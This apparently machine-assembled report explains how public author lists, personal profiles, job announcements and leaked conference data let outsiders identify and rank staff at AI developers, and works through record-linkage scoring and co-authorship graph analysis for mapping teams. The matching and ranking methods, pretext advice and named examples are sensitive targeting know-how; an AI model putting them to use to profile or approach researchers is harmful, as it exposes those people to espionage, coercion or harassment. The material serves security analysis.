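# Public exposure of AI researchers' identities and its use in targeting

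## Why would anyone want to know who works at an AI developer?

Public exposure of AI researchers' identities means that an outsider can learn from public sources who works at an AI developer (a company or laboratory that trains AI models) and often what they do there. Scientific papers list their authors, researchers keep personal websites and post on social media, and companies announce whom they have hired. Each of these is a public trace, which is anything openly readable that links a person to an employer, role, project or colleague. Gathering and analysing public information for a purpose is called open-source intelligence. Recruiters and journalists practise it every day, and a spy or thief can use it to work out whom to approach.

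### What an AI developer has that others want

The main targets are model weights and research secrets. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The research institute RAND (2024) noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* that training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief would pay only the running cost, and would also avoid the monitoring and restrictions that the developer puts on its own service.

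Research secrets are unpublished knowledge about a model's training: the data mixture, the settings and the failed experiments. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that knowledge of training methods can be worth more in some respects than any single model, because it can be used again for the next one. They cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They add that a training recipe is of little use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to follow it, though the thief can still sell it to someone who has them.

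An access holder is a person whose account, role or knowledge gives a route to model weights, training code or research secrets. An AI developer has to give some of its own people this access, and each of them is a possible way in for an attacker. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on sabotaged AI models, contrasts outsiders, who must break through a company's defences, with staff, who already have valid credentials and know the systems.

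The most obvious reason is to steal an employee's credentials. An intruder who has an employee's password and security code can do whatever that employee can. One of RAND's examples is the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which started with outdated media software on an employee's personal computer. A less obvious reason is to exploit an employee's authority. If a developer requires a second person to approve any access to the model weights, an attacker has reason to deceive the approver, even if that person never opens the files. The same is true of employees who create accounts or change permissions.

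The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and a developer has some chance of noticing someone taking a copy that large. A research secret may fit into a few sentences, which a person can remember. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is compact enough to leak in a conversation at a party. A thief can therefore get secrets from former employees as well as current ones, but needs someone with current access to steal weights.

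### Who wants the names

Foreign intelligence services can spend the most on finding the right person. In RAND's five classes of attackers, ranked by resources, a standard operation by a leading state agency involves roughly 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million. The rare top-priority operation involves 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. With that much time, a service can look beyond a person's job to circumstances such as debts, a grudge against the company, political sympathies, or relatives within the service's reach. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) described both spies who pose as ordinary employees and employees whom authoritarian home countries press into spying.

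Criminals want something to sell or hold to ransom, and a working login is often enough. They can get one through social engineering, which means deceiving or persuading a person into giving access or information. This takes the person's contact details and enough knowledge of their role to write a message they will believe. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated the technique feasible even for RAND's weakest class of attacker, a single person with limited security expertise, several days and up to $1,000.

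Rival employers mostly want to hire the person. Recruiting from a competitor is usually lawful, and a recruiter needs to know a candidate's role, track record and contact details. It becomes a problem when the new hire brings confidential knowledge along, which can happen even if nobody planned it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not recognise that what they know is proprietary.

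People who threaten violence need a location, such as a home address, an office entrance, or a talk at an announced time. Working for the company is enough to make someone a target. The person's project may matter little, and their access to files does not matter at all. Keeping access lists secret therefore does not protect staff whose employer is public knowledge. Threats can also be used to steal model weights. RAND counts extortion among the ways of getting at weights, and severe forms of extortion include threats against a target's family.

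### From a company to a person

Targeting runs through five stages. The adversary chooses an organisation, lists its people, ranks them, finds a pretext and makes the approach.

An attacker can choose a company without researching individuals, since the leading AI developers are few and famous. Listing its employees requires connecting names to the employer, and ranking them requires some idea of what each person does and perhaps of who might be willing to talk. The attacker then needs a pretext, which is a reason for contact that the person will accept, such as a question about a paper, an invitation to speak or a job offer. A good pretext depends on details of the person's work and acquaintances. Public identity therefore matters mainly for listing, ranking and creating a pretext. Once the message arrives, much depends on things that no website shows, including how wary the recipient is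 and whether a stolen password would work without a physical security key.

Attackers may also want an employee's name so they can impersonate that person to target someone else. In *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, Stan (2026) reported that the security firm Proofpoint found a China-aligned group had impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal the logins of AI policy experts.

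Some adversaries don't need a list of staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 44 routes to research secrets and class seven of them as human intelligence, which targets people rather than machines. Bribery, extortion and seduction normally begin with a chosen individual, but an adversary can also place its own candidate in a vacant job, gain leverage over the whole company through an investment, or send an agent to a conference to talk to whoever is there. Most of the other 37 routes go through software, equipment, premises or suppliers, so a developer that hid every name would still be exposed to most of the 44.

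The number of routes doesn't show which ones adversaries prefer, however. The 20 specialists at RAND's May 2025 workshop consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat to research secrets, though they based this on their judgment rather than a tally of incidents. The 32 people RAND interviewed for its earlier report on weights agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk but differed widely on how feasible the various human intelligence methods were.

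### Employment, role and access

Public information may show that someone works at an AI developer and what they work on. Neither fact establishes what they can access, but readers of a staff profile can easily assume it does.

A hypothetical developer might have 1,500 employees, of whom 200 work on training its next model and 30 can read a full copy of the weights. The 30 need not be among the 200, since several might run the storage systems or work in security and have never been named on a paper. A well-known researcher among the 200 may use the model all day through an interface that never exposes the weights. Public profiles become even less reliable as evidence of access over time, because a developer can withdraw an employee's account in an afternoon while the profile describing the old job stays online for years.

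A developer can check its own records to see who has access to model weights, but an outsider has to guess from people's employment and role. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer drastically cuts the number of authorised people, for instance to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. An outsider can infer less from a job title when fewer people have access.

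It is easier to guess who knows research secrets. Someone who helped design a training method knows the method, regardless of their account permissions. Techniques also have to be shared to be useful, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that many must reach engineers and IT staff well beyond the original team. A public description of someone's role is therefore fairly good evidence that they know something valuable, but weak evidence that they can copy the weights.

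### Warnings since 2024

Concern about security at AI laboratories became prominent in 2024. In March, Axios observed that Google and Microsoft had invested in counter-espionage for years, unlike the newer AI start-ups. RAND's report on model weights followed in May. In June, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies and had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, considered some of the top laboratories' protection against espionage "pitiful". The Situational Awareness essay *Lock Down the Labs* criticised laboratories for comparing their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than national defence projects. These judgements came from people with some inside knowledge, and outsiders had little means of checking them.

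RAND defines five security levels, each corresponding to a class of attacker. Level 3 is the lowest that should stop a malicious insider. A co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, a group working towards the highest level, estimated in *Security*, a May 2025 talk available on the FAR.AI website, that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. The speaker added that no public source gives this information.

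According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had already counted at least one leading model as irreversibly leaked, citing news coverage of models from Meta and Mistral, so whether any weights have been stolen depends partly on whether a leak counts as theft. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because several national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

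Companies and officials are responding to the threat of espionage without waiting for a public case. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had fallen behind China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). An alleged attempt to record conversations at OpenAI led to calls for tighter limits on what staff can access (DiMolfetta and Croxton, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, 2026). Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024 (Ma, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, 2026). OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026).

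Security guidance has meanwhile become more specific about personnel. RAND's 2024 benchmarks for protecting model weights start with basic training for new employees, then add an insider threat programme at level 3 and occasional integrity tests of staff at level 4. At level 5, they call for protection of executives and others who handle sensitive material. The 2026 benchmarks for protecting research secrets extend further into employees' private lives. Level 3 includes screening new hires. At level 4, staff with access to the most sensitive work must disclose relationships that could expose them to coercion, and travel abroad needs approval. Level 5 includes government-style clearance, or an equivalent check, and on-site living quarters.

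Vetting also appears in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda that draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It recommends adapting personnel checks to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, although this is not among its ten most important priorities.

The measure most directly relevant to public information about staff is at level 4 of the 2026 benchmarks, where a developer reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive research. This review could cover a profile that describes someone's current project, but probably not one that gives only a name and employer. Neither set of RAND benchmarks includes withholding staff names at any level.

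## What do papers, profiles and job announcements reveal?

AI developers often publish the longest public lists of their own staff, at the end of technical reports on new models. Researchers share more about themselves on personal websites and professional networks. Journalists and leakers disclose facts that neither the company nor the researcher chose to publish. Depending on the source, readers can learn a researcher's name, role, project, dates of employment, colleagues or contact details.

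### Author lists

Any author list gives names, an employer and a project. The publication date shows roughly when the work ended. The people listed are colleagues, though in a list of several hundred, many may never have met. How the developer arranges the names determines what else a reader learns.

A flat alphabetical list of contributors reveals the least. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) lists the contributors to two OpenAI models by surname, without roles. The list includes the chief executive, so being on it doesn't show that someone did technical work. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses the same format for a family of Google models. ByteDance's list for its Seed1.8 model hides slightly more, because some of the names are aliases used inside the company (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *Seed1.8 Model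 Card*). An alias makes someone harder to look up from outside, but it is also the name colleagues would expect to see in a message.

Several Chinese developers split the list into core contributors and other contributors. *GLM-5* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for Zhipu's model of that name, with about 50 people in the core group, and *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does it for one of Alibaba's models. The split shows who mattered most to the project, but not what they did. *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Tencent speech recognition model, reveals more. It lists 25 core contributors and 38 others, marks three of the core group as project leaders, and prints the leaders' work email addresses, so a reader can identify and contact them from that page alone.

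A contribution statement, the part of a paper that lists which author did which work, is even more specific. *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026) groups the contributors to a family of open-source language models by task. Its headings include pre-training data (11 names), mid-training data (17) and post-training data (30), the material a model learns from at successive stages of its training. Seven people appear under all three of these headings, and an underline marks the lead of a workstream.

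Some contribution statements give less detail. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026), about a model from the South Korean company Naver, uses broad roles such as technical writing, evaluation, and research and training. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Knutsen, Prutianova and colleagues, 2026) marks eight of 20 core contributors to a Google model as workstream leads without naming the workstreams, so readers learn who is senior but not what they lead. The same page does name a separate group that worked on the fine-tuning framework, software for adapting a trained model.

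The format of a contributor list affects how far a thief can narrow a search. Suppose a thief wants to know how a fictional developer chose its training data, and the developer's latest report names 400 people. A flat list leaves 400 candidates. A split list might reduce them to 60 core contributors, but most of those would work on something else, and the right person might not be among them. A list with 11 names under a pre-training data heading identifies the team, and an underlined name identifies its lead. The thief can also use the heading to choose what to write about, since people who work on data are more likely to answer questions about it. However, a task-level statement, like any description of a role, is much better evidence of what people know than of whether they can copy model weights.

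Some developers mark the names of people who have left. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (Abadji, Abdin et al., 2026) puts an asterisk beside former staff of Poolside, an AI developer. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Gui, Li et al., 2026) does the same for former staff of the Chinese company Meituan, and adds Chinese characters where two people's names look identical in Latin letters. The asterisk helps readers avoid writing to the wrong employer, but it also identifies people who know how the company trained its model and no longer come under its security rules or attend its security training.

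DeepSeek's reports show how closely such marks can date a departure. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists about 270 people in research and engineering and marks ten as having left. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from September, lists about 465 and marks nine. Seven of those nine appear in the earlier report without a mark, so they must have left between the two reports. DeepSeek may also have changed its rule for whom to include, so the longer list doesn't show that it hired 195 people in that time.

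The September report names individuals in an appendix. Its title page carries only the company's name and a shared mailbox, which looks like a team byline (publication under a group's or company's name, with no individuals listed). The appendix also lists 126 people under business and compliance, so finance and legal employees who would never appear on an ordinary scientific paper are as easy to find as researchers.

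A paper about a single internal system can reveal more about its authors than a report on a whole model. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform where DeepSeek's AI agents practise tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. The paper, published in September 2026, lists 131 authors, three of them affiliated with Tsinghua University. The first 15 names carry a dagger, which often indicates the main contributors. The paper links its authors' names to a system in daily use. It reports that one unit has about 160 machines and runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, and that separate components check users' identities and choose a machine for each job.

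The business outlet 第一财经 put the number of authors in its headline, *DeepSeek发新论文，作者超百人* (2026), which translates as "DeepSeek publishes new paper, with over a hundred authors". The list includes DeepSeek's founder, and others on it may have helped to design the platform or simply used it, so authorship doesn't show who can log in as an administrator.

Current reports commonly name individuals. OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Zhipu, Meituan, Naver and Poolside have published reports that do so since August 2025. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also lists individual authors for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 report in its references. These examples do not show whether Anthropic, Meta or xAI follow the same practice.

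Many of the reports accompany models whose weights anyone can download, including gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek's models, so nobody needs to deceive an author to get a copy. But the authors may know things about the training that the reports leave out, and some will be working on the next model.

Names also spread into other people's bibliographies. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) reprints the long author list of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. DeepSeek's sandbox paper reprints more than 200 names from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. These copies omit people's roles, but OpenAI could not withdraw them if it shortened its own lists.

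### Websites and code

Researchers keep personal websites so that employers, students and collaborators can find them. A site often brings together otherwise scattered details, such as a photograph, a dated career history, publications, an email address and current interests. Some sites also list upcoming talks, which show where the researcher will be and when. Researchers can change or remove what their sites say, which gives them more control than they have over a paper's author list, but search engines and archives may keep old versions.

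Public code repositories, where programmers store and share software, reveal narrower facts. Each change normally carries a name or username and a time, and sometimes an email address, so a reader can see which part of a program someone wrote and when they were active. Repositories also show what their authors are good at, but they don't expose secret training code, because a company or person chose to make them public.

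Papers can link a speciality to a small group of people. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites three of DeepSeek's public repositories and credits them to three, five and seven people. All three contain specialised routines that make AI chips run faster. In the report's appendix, these people would be a few among 465 names, with nothing to mark their speciality.

### Conference profiles and the OpenReview leak

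People who submit or review papers for AI conferences register with a conference system. They usually enter their employers, an email address and their close collaborators, so that organisers can avoid asking them to judge a friend's work. Much of this profile may be public. The system keeps reviewers' assignments confidential and hides authors' names from reviewers during review.

In November 2025 a flaw in OpenReview, a platform that many AI conferences use, exposed this confidential part. According to ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, its organisers learned of the flaw on the morning of 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. Within another hour, the organisers heard that a dataset covering more than 10,000 submissions, 45% of the conference's total, was already circulating. It contained the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, the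 senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision. The next day someone posted comments on 600 papers, identifying the reviewers of each. All the publicly hosted copies of the dataset that the organisers knew of were offline by 1 December, but nobody can tell how many people had saved one.

People used the names at once. The organisers found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers were harassing and intimidating reviewers and offering them bribes. ICLR later added in a retrospective that the flaw had existed for three weeks before the mass download, and that many of the threats and attempts at collusion came from outside the research community. The conference had 18,054 reviewers that year, but neither account gives the number who received threats or offers.

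Other conferences were less affected. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* said the incident exposed identities across many conferences in the field. ACL Rolling Review, which handles research on language, described the effect on its own reviewing as "very minor" compared with ICLR in its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025).

Reviewers' names are of limited use to someone who wants an AI developer's secrets, but authors' names are more useful because they connect people with work they have not yet published under their names. Bribe offers followed the leak within a few weeks, a rare case in which the time between exposure and approach is known. The people offering bribes wanted better scores for papers, not model weights, and needed only the name of someone who could change a score.

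### Professional networks

People usually describe their jobs on professional networking sites to help them find better ones, and they can give more detail than their employers would publish. The best available measurement comes from defence work in Australia. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) published figures from the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the country's domestic security service, showing that more than 35,000 Australians had profiles on a single site that indicated access to sensitive and potentially classified information. About 7,000 of them mentioned work in defence, and 400 said they worked on AUKUS, Australia's security partnership with Britain and the United States.

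Cyber Daily's *ASIO boss confirms multiple defence industry companies targeted by foreign espionage* (2025) quotes the speech by ASIO's head, Mike Burgess, that the figures come from. Burgess said the 7,000 profiles included the specific project, team and critical technologies that people worked with. Nearly 2,500 people said they had a security clearance, and 1,300 claimed to work in the national security community.

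The AUKUS figure rose from about 400 to more than 2,000 when ASIO included broader references to "submarines" and "nuclear". Some of the added people may have nothing to do with the partnership. But many people on sensitive projects may describe the subject of their work without naming the project, and a reader who knows the field could often work out the project's name. Much the same applies to an AI researcher who writes "large-scale training" instead of naming an unreleased model.

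ASIO's figures are based on what people wrote about themselves, which may be exaggerated or out of date. They don't give a rate of disclosure because they don't include the total number of Australians who have such access. International Intrigue's *Australia’s spooks just dropped an explosive annual ‘Threat Assessment’* reported an earlier figure of 14,000 Australians who advertised a clearance or work in the intelligence community, but that count used a different definition, so the figures don't show a trend.

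AI researchers have less reason to be discreet than these Australians. Employment at an AI developer is not classified, and being associated with a famous laboratory helps a career. At least as large a share of them probably describe their work in public, although ASIO's count cannot confirm this.

A profile also gives strangers a way to contact its owner. For the *Fortune* article *Federal workers are advertising their security clearances on LinkedIn*, Taylor (2022) sent connection requests to a handful of Americans whose profiles advertised a top-level clearance. Almost all accepted, though Taylor was a stranger, but none then answered questions about why they publicised the clearance. The sample is tiny, and accepting a request is far less serious than revealing a secret, but on many networks it lets the new contact see more of a profile and send messages directly.

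One person's disclosure can expose others. Stuart McKenzie of the security firm Mandiant told Taylor that people who reveal recent work on a sensitive project also raise the risk for their former colleagues. An AI researcher with no profile may still be easy to link to a team if several teammates name it and one posts a photograph of a team dinner.

### Posts about a new job

Researchers who change employers often announce it on social media. A typical post gives the date and the old role, and the researcher names the new employer in the same post or a few weeks later. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), a Chinese article about departures from Google, describes two announcements on consecutive days in June 2026. A joint lead of Google's Gemini models was going to OpenAI, and a Nobel laureate was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years. A month earlier, a founding member of OpenAI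 had announced a move to Anthropic's pre-training team.

People this well known could hardly change employers in secret. Less famous researchers' moves also become visible, even if they post nothing, because their next paper or an updated profile shows the new employer. According to the same article, more and more leading researchers' profile pages now list "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" instead of "Google".

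A job change shows how current a person's knowledge of their former employer is. Someone who left last week knows the methods the company uses now, unlike someone who left two years ago. RAND's report on research secrets cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months. If that rate still holds, two-year-old methods need about eight times as much computing power as current ones. Some knowledge stays useful longer, such as which ideas failed and who on the team is unhappy.

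People who change jobs also expect to hear from strangers in the weeks around the move. Recruiters, investors, journalists and future colleagues have ordinary reasons to write to someone who has just announced a departure, and that person has good reason to reply. This makes a false approach harder to notice among the real ones. After the move, new employees don't yet know the IT or security staff, so it is harder for them to tell whether a message supposedly from one of them is genuine.

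### Lists that other people compile

Meta's recruitment for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI organisation it created in 2025, shows how much about employees can become public without any action on their part. In a memo announcing the unit, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg named its two leaders and 11 other recruits, with their previous employers and what they had done there. Siegler counted seven from OpenAI, two from Google, one from Anthropic and one from the start-up Sesame in *Zuck's Eleven*. The reporter Huang covered the unit in a series of organisation charts in *The People With Power at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Such charts also show who reports to whom, which is rarely clear from an author list.

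In July 2025 an X user posted a spreadsheet that supposedly covered all 44 people in Meta's Superintelligence team. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* reported that the user attributed it to an anonymous Meta employee. According to the post, half the team came from China, 75% were first-generation immigrants and 75% had doctorates. It also said that 40% had come from OpenAI, 20% from DeepMind and 15% from Scale, which supplies training data, and that a fifth held a grade of L8 or higher. The user guessed that each person earned between $10 million and $100 million a year.

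The pay range was a guess, and the rest depended on an unnamed source. If accurate, the spreadsheet included facts that author lists leave out. Internal grades help an outsider rank employees. Country of origin could help a foreign intelligence service look for employees whose relatives it can reach, though it is not evidence of disloyalty.

Journalists also track job moves across the industry. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), which draws on the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, describes more than 100 senior departures from China's leading internet companies in a year. Nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed, ByteDance's model unit, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. The article gives names, former roles and destinations for the more prominent people.

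It also reports that, according to recruiters, an offer below 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year was no longer competitive for a senior DeepSeek researcher. Recruiters profit when salaries rise, so the figure may be too high. Even so, this sort of detail would help someone posing as a recruiter make a believable offer.

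## How are separate public traces joined into a map of an organisation?

An analyst first has to decide whether a name on an author list and a profile on a professional network refer to the same person, a task called record linkage. The analyst can then connect people who have worked together and look for teams and go-betweens. Most published experiments with these methods studied ordinary companies, though researchers have also mapped one AI developer, DeepSeek, from its papers.

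### Matching records

A shared name is weak evidence that two records describe the same person. Publication data credit more than 2,000 academics with at least one article every day of the year, according to the white paper *The myth of the academic superstar*. Most of these profiles combine several people with the same name, and some combine hundreds. Databases also split one person's work across several profiles. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) attributes this to initials, abbreviations and different spelling conventions, and notes that scholars who move abroad need particular care because their affiliations change too.

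Analysts therefore compare several attributes and give more weight to rare ones. The standard method, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969, uses two probabilities for each attribute:

- m is the probability that two records agree on the attribute if they describe the same person. It is usually a little below 1, because people move house and editors misspell names.
- u is the probability that two records agree if they describe different people. It is high for a common attribute and tiny for a rare one.

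If the records agree, the attribute adds log(m/u) to the score. If they disagree, it adds log((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. With logarithms to base 2, every extra point doubles the odds that the records match.

Suppose an analyst compares a researcher's publication record with a profile on a professional network. Both show the same surname, speciality and doctoral university, but they list different cities.

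| Attribute | Result | m | u | Odds multiplied by | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname (1 person in 100 has it) | agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | +6.6 |
| Speciality | agrees | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | +4.2 |
| Doctoral university | agrees | 0.90 | 0.002 | 450 | +8.8 |
| City | differs | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.22 | −2.2 |
| Total | | | | about 171,000 | +17.4 |

If the network has a million profiles and only one is right, the odds of a match start at about one to a million. Multiplying them by 171,000 raises them to about 0.17 to 1, which is still only a 15% chance of a match. Among a million strangers, about one would produce the same pattern by accident.

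A rare surname is much stronger evidence of a match. If only one person in 100,000 has the surname, u falls to 0.00001 and its weight rises from 6.6 to 16.5. With the other three attributes unchanged, the chance of a match is then more than 99%.

Knowing a researcher's employer can help identify them as much as a rare name does. If the analyst searches only the 1,500 people whose profiles name a particular AI developer, and the attributes are as common there as elsewhere, the odds that a matching profile belongs to the researcher with the common surname are about 114 to 1. An author list with a company's name at the top is useful to an outsider partly because it reduces the number of people the analyst has to search to find each researcher.

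Adding the weights assumes that the attributes are independent, which they often aren't. If the university is famous for speech recognition, many of its graduates will also share that speciality, so the score will be too high. Analysts can allow for this by accepting matches above one threshold, rejecting those below a lower one, and checking the pairs in between by hand.

Employers' names need matching too. OpenAlex, an open database of research publications, reports in its post *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* that publications refer to the University of British Columbia in almost 200,000 different ways. For most academic institutions, more than 98% of the links that OpenAlex's software makes are correct, and it finds more than 90% of the links it should. These error rates still produce millions of errors across more than 500 million works.

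OpenAlex checked about 2.5 million affiliation entries for 192 organisations on government watch lists and found that 6,191 belonged to other organisations. One Japanese engineering company had been linked to a Chinese organisation under US export restrictions because both names contained some form of "system equipment". Companies with short names made of ordinary words are especially prone to such errors, and many AI start-ups have names like this.

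### Drawing the graph

Once the records are matched, the analyst can treat each person as a node in a graph and draw an edge between any two who have a connection, such as a joint paper or a friendship on a social network. Several standard measures then describe each person's position in the graph.

Six people, A to F, work at a fictional developer. A, B, C and D have each written papers with the other three. D has also written with E, and E has written with F. A map that links each pair of co-authors has eight edges.

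Degree is the number of edges a person has. D has four; A, B and C have three each; E has two; and F has one. A high degree suggests that the person works with many colleagues.

Betweenness counts how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. A, B and C can reach E and F only through D, so D lies between six pairs and scores six. E lies between F and each of the other four people, so E scores four. A, B, C and F score zero. E has fewer connections than A but looks much more like a go-between. A related measure, closeness, is based on the average distance to everyone else. D averages 1.2 steps from the others, and E averages 1.6.

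Community detection divides the graph into groups with many edges inside them and few between them. A common score for a division is modularity, the share of edges that fall inside the groups minus the share expected if the edges were placed at random while each person kept the same number of edges. Putting A, B, C and D in one group and E and F in another places seven of the eight edges inside a group. The expected share is 0.695, so the modularity is 0.875 − 0.695 = 0.18. Moving D into the group with E and F lowers it to 0.12. An algorithm would therefore return a team of four and a team of two, linked through D and E.

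That may be wrong in several ways. The six edges among A, B, C and D might come from a single paper with four authors, two of whom never met. D and E might have written together as students, before either joined the company. A colleague who supervises all six but never publishes is missing from the graph.

The scores are also sensitive to missing edges. Suppose A and F work together every day but have never published together. Adding an edge between them cuts D's betweenness from 6 to 2.5 and E's from 4 to 0.5, so E no longer looks like a go-between even though E's own edges are the same.

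Long author lists also hide teams, because the graph connects everyone on a paper to everyone else. A paper with n authors creates n(n − 1)/2 edges, so the DeepSeek paper on sandboxes, with its 131 authors, would create 8,515. An analyst can reduce the effect by giving each edge a weight of 1/(n − 1), so that an edge from a two-author paper counts 130 times as much as one from a paper with 131. Large technical reports are more useful when the analyst compares several of them, or when they divide their authors by task.

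### Maps of ordinary companies

Companies have long been able to draw such graphs of themselves. In 2004 researchers mapped teams at Hewlett-Packard from more than a million internal emails. In *Organization Mining Using Online Social Networks* (2013), Fire, Puzis and Elovici asked whether outsiders could get similar results from public information alone.

The researchers chose six well-known technology companies, which they did not name, and in 2012 collected public Facebook profiles of people who said they worked there. Their software gave priority to people with many friends at the company, since friends often share an employer. Of the 77,288 profiles it opened, 17,096 (22%) belonged to employees. The share was more than half at one medium-sized company, but less than 1% at a small hardware company, where 165 of 22,992 profiles belonged to employees.

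The researchers then ranked each company's employees by eight measures of centrality, including degree, betweenness and closeness, and checked whether the top people were managers. Ranking by closeness put the most managers in the top 20, an average of 76% across the six companies, compared with about 72% for degree and betweenness.

These percentages mean little without knowing how many of the employees were managers. The researchers identified the jobs of 4,767 employees, and the share who were managers differed widely between companies.

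| Company | Employees found | Managers among all staff with known jobs | Managers among the top 20 by closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small hardware | 165 | 24% | 30% |
| Small software | 320 | 45% | 75% |
| Medium telecommunications | 1,429 | 49% | 95% |
| Medium software and outsourcing | 3,862 | 15% | 82% |
| Large information technology | 5,793 | 29% | 75% |
| Large hardware and software | 5,524 | 50% | 100% |

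At the outsourcing company, using the ranking made finding a manager more than five times as likely as picking at random did, but at the small hardware company it barely helped. These results may overstate how well the ranking worked. The researchers seem to have left out people whose jobs they could not establish, since 82% of 20 is not a whole number. They also defined managers broadly, counting team leaders and project managers as well as vice presidents.

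Of the 85 managers who ranked in a top 20 by closeness, 34 had not given their position on Facebook. Fire and colleagues confirmed their jobs from other public sources, such as professional profiles and search results. The researchers could use the graph to decide whom to look up, but they could not identify these jobs from the graph alone.

The centrality scores were much less useful for classifying every employee. The researchers trained several kinds of software to predict from the scores whether an employee was a manager. At the telecommunications company, the best was right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always giving the more common answer. At the large information technology company, the figures were 72% and 71%.

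Community detection found real divisions of the companies, including research teams in different countries, an international group of senior managers and a start-up that one company had bought. It also found an amateur sports team, which the algorithm could not distinguish from a department because both consist of people who know one another. The researchers had to read members' profiles to work out what each group was, and they labelled each group by the jobs, locations and careers of most of its members.

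A group at the same university also measured how much more an outsider could learn by befriending employees. *The Security of Organizations and Individuals in Online Social Networks* (Elyashar, 2016) reports the results, which first appeared in 2012. The researchers mapped three companies from a Facebook account with no friends, then mapped them again from fake accounts that had sent friend requests to employees. The employees accepted 142 of the 289 requests.

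The fake friendships exposed between 7% and 14% more employees, and between 8% and 22% more connections. At the largest company, the number of employees found rose from 1,484 to 1,675, and connections from 19,484 to 23,823. But the account with no friends had already used public information to find about nine-tenths of the employees, and most of the connections, in each company's final map.

The map helped the researchers choose whom to approach. In another experiment, Elyashar and colleagues picked ten employees at random in each of several companies and used fake accounts to send friend requests, first to those employees' colleagues and then to the employees themselves. On Facebook, between four and seven of the ten accepted at each of three companies. On Xing, a German professional network, two accepted at one company and six at another. The networks blocked several other fake accounts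 before the researchers could finish using them. The experiment had no comparison group of employees contacted without this preparation, so it doesn't show how much the shared friends helped.

These studies are from the early 2010s, when people left much more of their Facebook profiles open, so the numbers should not be applied to an AI developer today. But the basic method doesn't depend on Facebook. AI researchers reveal many of their working relationships by publishing joint papers, which they cannot later make private.

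### Mapping DeepSeek from its papers

The clearest example for an AI developer comes from research on education and migration. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, examined where DeepSeek's researchers had trained. Zegart and Johnston took the author lists of five papers that the company published between January 2024 and early 2025 and looked up each name in OpenAlex, which records researchers' publications, citations and past affiliations.

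The five papers credited 223 people. The researchers found profiles for all but 11, then counted how many of the papers each person had worked on. Fifty-five people had worked on two, 64 on three, about 50 on four and 31, or 14%, on all five. The study calls these 31 people the "Key Team". They can be identified as a group only by comparing the five papers' credits.

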